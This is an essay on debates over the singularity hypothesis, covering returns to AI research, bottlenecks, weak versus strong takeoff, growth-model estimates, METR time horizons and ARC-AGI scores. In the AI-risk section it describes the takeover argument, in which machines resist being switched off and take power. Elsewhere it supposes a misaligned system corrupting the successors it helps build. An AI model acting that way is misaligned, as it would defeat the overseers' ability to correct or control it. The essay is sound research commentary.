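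That answer is fair to the paper, but it leaves open how strong a reason for doubt diminishing returns are. The assumption that offsets them here is that AI researchers add to the supply of research, which is part of what "self-improving AI" means. We still need evidence that the additional research outweighs the additional difficulty. Diminishing returns are hardly a reason for doubt if *r* is well above 1, but nearly a sufficient one if it is well below 1.

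Sevilla then argued more broadly that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace people in most economically useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Even with weaker assumptions, he said, growth could be up to ten times faster than in today's richest economies. Thorstad replied that his paper was about the technological singularity, not the economic one, which economists generally regard as a fringe idea. He also distinguished accelerating growth, where the percentage rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, such as a tenfold jump, where the rate has risen to a higher level and may stay there.

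The distinction between the two kinds of growth is sound, but a strict separation between technology and economics is harder to defend. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that economists generally regard innovation as the main cause of long-run growth. The 2012 definition that Thorstad adopts also lets the growing quantity be anything, including GDP, as he later told Into AI Safety. He chose intelligence for his paper and may keep to that choice, but models of how research accelerates are still relevant if machines become more intelligent through better research.

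Thorstad also told Sevilla that anyone who wanted to change economists' minds should hire economists and publish in leading economics journals. Two years later, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) partly met this standard with *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, automation strengthens two feedback loops, one between different fields of research and one through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

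Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That is a substantive reply to the claim that one bottleneck is enough to halt an explosion. But much of Thorstad's doubt is about whether automation would spread that fast, which a simulation can't establish.

### The weak singularity hypothesis

Some of the disagreement on the forum was about what the hypothesis says. Riley Harris, who wrote the summary, thought that AI might automate most work without being able to overpower humanity, and that only AI that could overpower humanity warranted the alarm. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed an intermediate definition, under which a singularity would mean the world economy growing more than tenfold in a decade (about 26 percent a year). He noted that people might remain easily in control throughout.

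Kirk-Giannini and Davidson take a similar approach in *Rebooting the Singularity*. About half of the paper covers measurements of progress in machine learning, and the other half is philosophical and separates a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one. The strong hypothesis, like the traditional one, requires sustained growth to vastly superhuman intelligence. The weak one is that AI systems doing AI research will bring a burst of progress large enough to matter for safety. They consider the weak version nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend. Kirk-Giannini (2026) presented the same case in a lecture at Syracuse University in February.

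The weaker hypothesis is easier to defend because it doesn't need *r* to be above 1. Suppose that human researchers double some AI capability every 24 months, and that AI systems then increase the research workforce tenfold overnight. If ten times the workforce works ten times as fast, the next doubling takes 2.4 months. Now let *r* be 0.8, so that growth slows from then on. The first five doublings still take only about a year and a half, instead of ten years at the old pace. They bring a 32-fold improvement, which is far short of a thousandfold but enough to surprise people. Thorstad is right about fishing-out in this example, but the early growth is still fast enough to be worrying.

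The case for worrying about such a burst is mostly that people and institutions might not keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by compressing the last century's events into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within a day, it would probably have chosen a far riskier course. If technology speeds up tenfold while people and institutions don't, the effect is much like everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

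Ord thinks that even a tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the growth curve, would bring many of the dangers. AI capabilities could run ahead of safety research. Larger jumps between models would take away the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones, and a lead of a few months could become decisive. A misaligned system that helped to build its successors might also corrupt them all. Thorstad's bottleneck example caps the speedup at tenfold, so it is compatible with the speedup that worries Ord.

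The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that a rapid, safety-relevant change in AI capabilities is credible.

Thorstad dislikes this reply. He describes the weak hypothesis as the claim that AI will improve, but not at an accelerating rate, and will reach general intelligence without becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He told Into AI Safety that this is "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion", and that people use the word "weak" to back away from their earlier claims. He thought it telling that they cite nobody for the new definition.

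Thorstad is right that defenders can't rescue the old claim by changing it, and that the new one needs its own evidence. But his description leaves out the claim that makes the weak hypothesis interesting, that AI research done by AI causes the improvement and makes it fast. Someone who never believed in machines a thousand times more intelligent than people isn't retreating by defending the weak hypothesis. Thorstad acknowledged in the interview that Epoch AI and people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had built models to argue against his view, but said he more often got other responses.

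He was harsher about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. It left him "pretty disheartened". He considered its authors serious people who could have done better, but thought they had packaged their research as a story, with a blogger's help, for readers who would mostly skim it, and that the arguments were missing when one looked closely. He named no particular error in the interview. His complaint fits his general policy of answering papers rather than forum posts, since he thinks only the arguments about the singularity and about power-seeking AI have been developed well enough to deserve an academic reply. One drawback of this policy is that objections can appear on the forum first, as the one about *r* did, well before most of the papers discussed here.

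### What the dispute means for AI risk

The singularity hypothesis matters to Thorstad because others have used it to argue that AI threatens humanity. The argument he attributes to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, combines the hypothesis with two further claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. According to instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals would want many of the same things along the way, such as resources and not being switched off. Together, the three claims suggest that superintelligent machines could soon exist, need not share human values and would have reasons to take power from us. *Summary* reports that if the singularity hypothesis is doubtful, people should worry less about extinction from AI to the extent that their worry rested on this argument.

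One reader objected that machines don't have to improve themselves recursively to be intelligent enough for the other two claims to apply. Thorstad replied that he doesn't deny this in the paper. An argument from those two claims alone is a separate one, which he thinks is harder to make but doesn't try to refute there.

The case for AI risk is harder to make without the singularity hypothesis, which implied that machines would be so intelligent that nobody needed to explain how they could defeat humanity, and would arrive so suddenly that nobody would have time to stop them. Without it, a writer has to explain where the machines' power comes from and why people don't notice the danger and correct it. The weak hypothesis partly answers both questions. A burst of progress leaves less time for correction, and the EA Forum commenter argued that if AI supplies orders of magnitude more intellectual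 labour than people do, it matters less whether any single system is a genius. But a large AI workforce wouldn't necessarily be disloyal. Cotton-Barratt's scenario, in which growth is explosive and people stay in charge, remains possible, so a writer still has to give a reason to expect the systems to turn against their makers.

Thorstad sees a second dependence, in arguments for longtermism. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20 percent in this century and in every later one. Humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries is then only about 11 percent, so saving it from one danger now buys much less future than longtermists hope for. He compares it to curing an illness in a patient in their nineties. To avoid this result, longtermists often say that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a billion years.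 When he asks why it should fall so far, he told Into AI Safety, the most popular answer is that superintelligent AI will protect us, which brings the singularity hypothesis back in. (He himself thinks that the present risk is much lower than 20 percent.)

If the weak hypothesis is true, a few years of very fast progress could be dangerous enough to justify a great deal of work on AI safety, if only for the sake of people alive today. But the hypothesis gives much less reason to believe that whoever survives those years will be almost perfectly safe for a billion years afterward.

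## Estimates and observations of AI-driven AI research

If AI systems take over AI research, progress speeds up if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1 for AI software, and slows down if it is below 1. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson rely on estimates from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which surveys ways to measure returns to research.

### Estimating *r* for software

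The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research going into it. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. It works if both have grown steadily for long enough, but otherwise it can be badly wrong, as it is for chess, where they have their best data. They estimated how much improvements to the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024 reduced the computing power it needed to play at a given level. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

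Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a naive *r* of about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the standard growth model to 255 data points, allowing for random noise and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network. This gave an *r* of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The fitted figure implies a slowdown rather than the acceleration implied by the naive one, although it isn't precise enough to exclude 1. The *r* of about 5 for computer chips also comes from dividing growth rates, so it may be too high as well.

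For four other kinds of software, they had only one figure for progress over a whole period. In computer vision, for example, the computing power needed for a given performance halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject. Since one figure isn't enough to determine several unknowns in a model, they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a very wide range of possible values (for *r*, from 0.03 to 37, centred on 1) and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

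| Software | Median *r* | 90 percent interval | Naive *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but three of the intervals include 1. The fourth, for logic solvers, is based on a rough calculation. Erdil and colleagues got a doubling time of two years by combining Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

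Counting authors also leaves out the computing power they use. If researchers made faster progress partly because they could run more experiments, *r* for research labour alone is lower than these figures. This matters for Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, because AI systems could multiply research labour much faster than anyone could build new data centres.

But the same paper weakens some of the evidence on Thorstad's side. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues get an *r* of about 0.25, close to Bloom and colleagues' figure of about 0.3. They then tested whether the number of researchers affects productivity at all, and found no statistically significant effect. The low *r* for the economy therefore depends on having some other reason to believe that more researchers raise productivity.

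### Misreported figures and copied researchers

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use the software estimates to argue that strong growth in machine learning is plausible. When Kirk-Giannini shared the paper on the EA Forum, a commenter noticed that two numbers didn't match the source. The paper gave *r* for linear programming as 1.51, but the source's median is 1.08, and it gave the lower end of an interval as 0.082 instead of 0.82.

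Kirk-Giannini admitted the misplaced decimal point. He said that 1.51 was the naive estimate, and that he had meant to use naive estimates throughout but had mistakenly used the median, 1.58, for learning by trial and error. He prefers the naive figures because he thinks a simple calculation is less exposed to errors in the choice of model. Erdil and colleagues recommend the medians instead, because the naive method depends on the same model and has other problems. The chess example seems to support their view. The corrections change little, because the medians for these four kinds of software are still above 1 and most of the intervals still include 1.

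The commenter's other objection, that a thousand copies of one AI researcher are not worth a thousand researchers, could matter more. The commenter worried about groupthink, pointed out that AI systems need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in accuracy, and doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would come up with ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel instead of all trying to improve one answer. This answers the point about accuracy, but it is less convincing about ideas if research depends more on a few very good ones than on the number of tasks completed.

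How useful the copies would have to be for progress to accelerate depends on *r*. If *r* is 1.44, as in computer vision, doubling the number of copies has to produce at least 62 percent more useful research. If *r* is 1.08, it has to produce at least 90 percent more, so the copies would have to be nearly as good as new people.

### A forecast from 2025

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use estimates like these to forecast what happens once AI has fully automated AI research. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. The result depends on how much faster research goes at first, on *r*, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They give each of these a range, draw values at random many times, and count how often an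 explosion of a given size results. For *r*, they rely on computer vision again, with a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The limits are the most speculative part of the simulation. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper, one of the authors said they had asked various people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, then had others review the guesses. The author agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

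A wider range should also allow for closer limits than Davidson and Houlden assume. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several that could stop progress well short of the best possible intelligence. Neural networks might be a poor design even at their best, the available training data might lack important information, or the AI that starts the process might have flaws it can't overcome.

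Three years of progress in one year falls far short of Bostrom's curve. It means going a little over three times as fast for a year, which even Thorstad's example of a bottleneck would allow. The forecast therefore mostly supports the weak singularity hypothesis. It also assumes that AI has already automated AI research, so it does not estimate how soon that will happen.

### Cheaper research and the work left to people

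The standard growth model adds all research together, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This objection is similar to the forum commenter's worry about copies.

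Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, instead divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve in efficiency, by getting more research out of the same computers on tasks it can already do, or in capability, by taking over tasks from people. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. In the long run, the smaller *r* determines how fast progress accelerates.

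Tadepalli's model includes Thorstad's bottleneck but lets it shrink. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can speed up only so much:

maximum speedup = (1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If people are still needed for a tenth of the tasks and σ is zero, so that nothing can make up for a missing task, research goes at most ten times faster, as in the 100-hour example. With Tadepalli's main estimate of σ, 0.61, the maximum is about 370 times. If the human share falls to a hundredth, the maximum rises to 100 times even if σ is zero. So the bottleneck prevents lasting acceleration only if the human share shrinks too slowly.

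To estimate how fast the work that only people can do shrinks, Tadepalli uses a measure from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

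The efficiency return is 1.07, much closer to the threshold, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and describes the past.

Most of the uncertainty is about how fast AI becomes more efficient, and estimates vary widely. By one estimate, based on the prices of publicly available models, the computing power needed to reach a given score on a science test falls more than threefold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well for models of any size, is about 9 percent a year. No explosion occurs in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, while one occurs in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli also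 lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate of *r* for language models, which is 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. That would be much more favorable to the hypothesis.

An *r* of 1.07 would technically mean an explosion, but a slow one. In the simple model with λ = 1, if the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes about 4 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take a little over eight years, compared with ten years if the doubling time stayed at 12 months. At first, whether *r* is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes much less practical difference than how fast progress is when AI takes over the research.

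Tadepalli's capability figure looks reliable, but it depends on treating longer tasks as harder. He takes the spread of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's test, which includes nothing longer than 16 hours, whereas research projects can take months. Ord thinks time horizons are probably the wrong tool for tracking an intelligence explosion. A system could do every task of the kind in the test with perfect reliability and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

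The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A larger AI workforce can think of more experiments but must still run them on the same chips. Including this limit would presumably make an explosion less likely, so the model does little to weaken Thorstad's argument about hardware.

### When cycles stop getting shorter

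Another bottleneck is that cycles of improvement can't shrink towards zero, as Ord points out. Suppose that a new AI model takes nine months to design and one month to train, and that AI keeps speeding up the design but can't speed up the training. Progress accelerates as the cycle shrinks from ten months towards one. As in Thorstad's 100-hour example, growth then stops accelerating because some steps can't be shortened. If each cycle still brings the same percentage gain, growth continues at about ten times its original rate.

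Progress could still accelerate if each cycle brought a larger percentage gain than the last. Fishing-out tends to shrink these gains, but better AI researchers might find more improvements to include in each new model. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their cycles take, particularly the main stages of training. Those figures would help determine how much room for acceleration remains, which Thorstad's general argument about bottlenecks can't do.

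### Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies could observe some of this directly. Tadepalli notes that they already report faster research from using AI, but that each publishes different statistics and it is unclear whether these are the right ones for predicting an explosion. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic took a step towards measuring the human share of research. They divided the company's work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only overall shares, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so Tadepalli had to infer the human share from time horizons instead.

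In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the case rested on a survey of how staff used AI. METR thought the survey was of little use for judging the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty people have in accurately judging what they were asked about. It also thought the report's argument omitted an important possibility, that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it does all of it.

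An early speedup of that kind could be enough for the weak hypothesis, but the hypothesis Thorstad argues against requires more. In the terms he used on the forum, a company that measured a faster pace than before would have shown that its growth had accelerated, but two rates from two periods can't show whether growth is still accelerating.

### A test with a ceiling

None of this establishes how fast the intelligence of AI systems is growing, which is what Thorstad's definition is about. In a footnote, he suggests a possible measure, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), created by the AI researcher François Chollet. It consists of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Chollet thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so he designed the puzzles to reward solving unfamiliar problems over recall.

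Scores on the second version of the test have risen very fast from a low start. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent.

As with chess ratings, how much growth a rise in scores represents depends on the scale. If a later system scored 90 percent, the share of correct answers would have risen 30-fold and the share of wrong answers would have fallen almost tenfold, while the odds of solving a puzzle would have risen about 290-fold. Two scores also fit any kind of curve, including a straight line. More scores in between would help, but only until systems approached the maximum of 100 percent. A system with odds of a thousand to one scores 99.9 percent, and one with odds of a million to one scores 99.9999 percent. On a test with a few hundred puzzles, both would usually miss at most a puzzle or two. The scores would then look the same whether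 ability grew exponentially, hyperbolically or not at all.

A measure can also exaggerate progress. Ord imagines measuring a system by the average time between its failures. If the system becomes perfectly reliable on a certain date, that average goes to infinity then, like Bostrom's curve, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

When models approach the maximum score on a test, its makers usually write a harder one. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced the third version of its ARC-AGI test in *ARC-AGI-3*, leading models scored below 1 percent. But scores on the old and new tests are not on a common scale, so nobody can join them into one growth curve. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research and how much from people with more chips.
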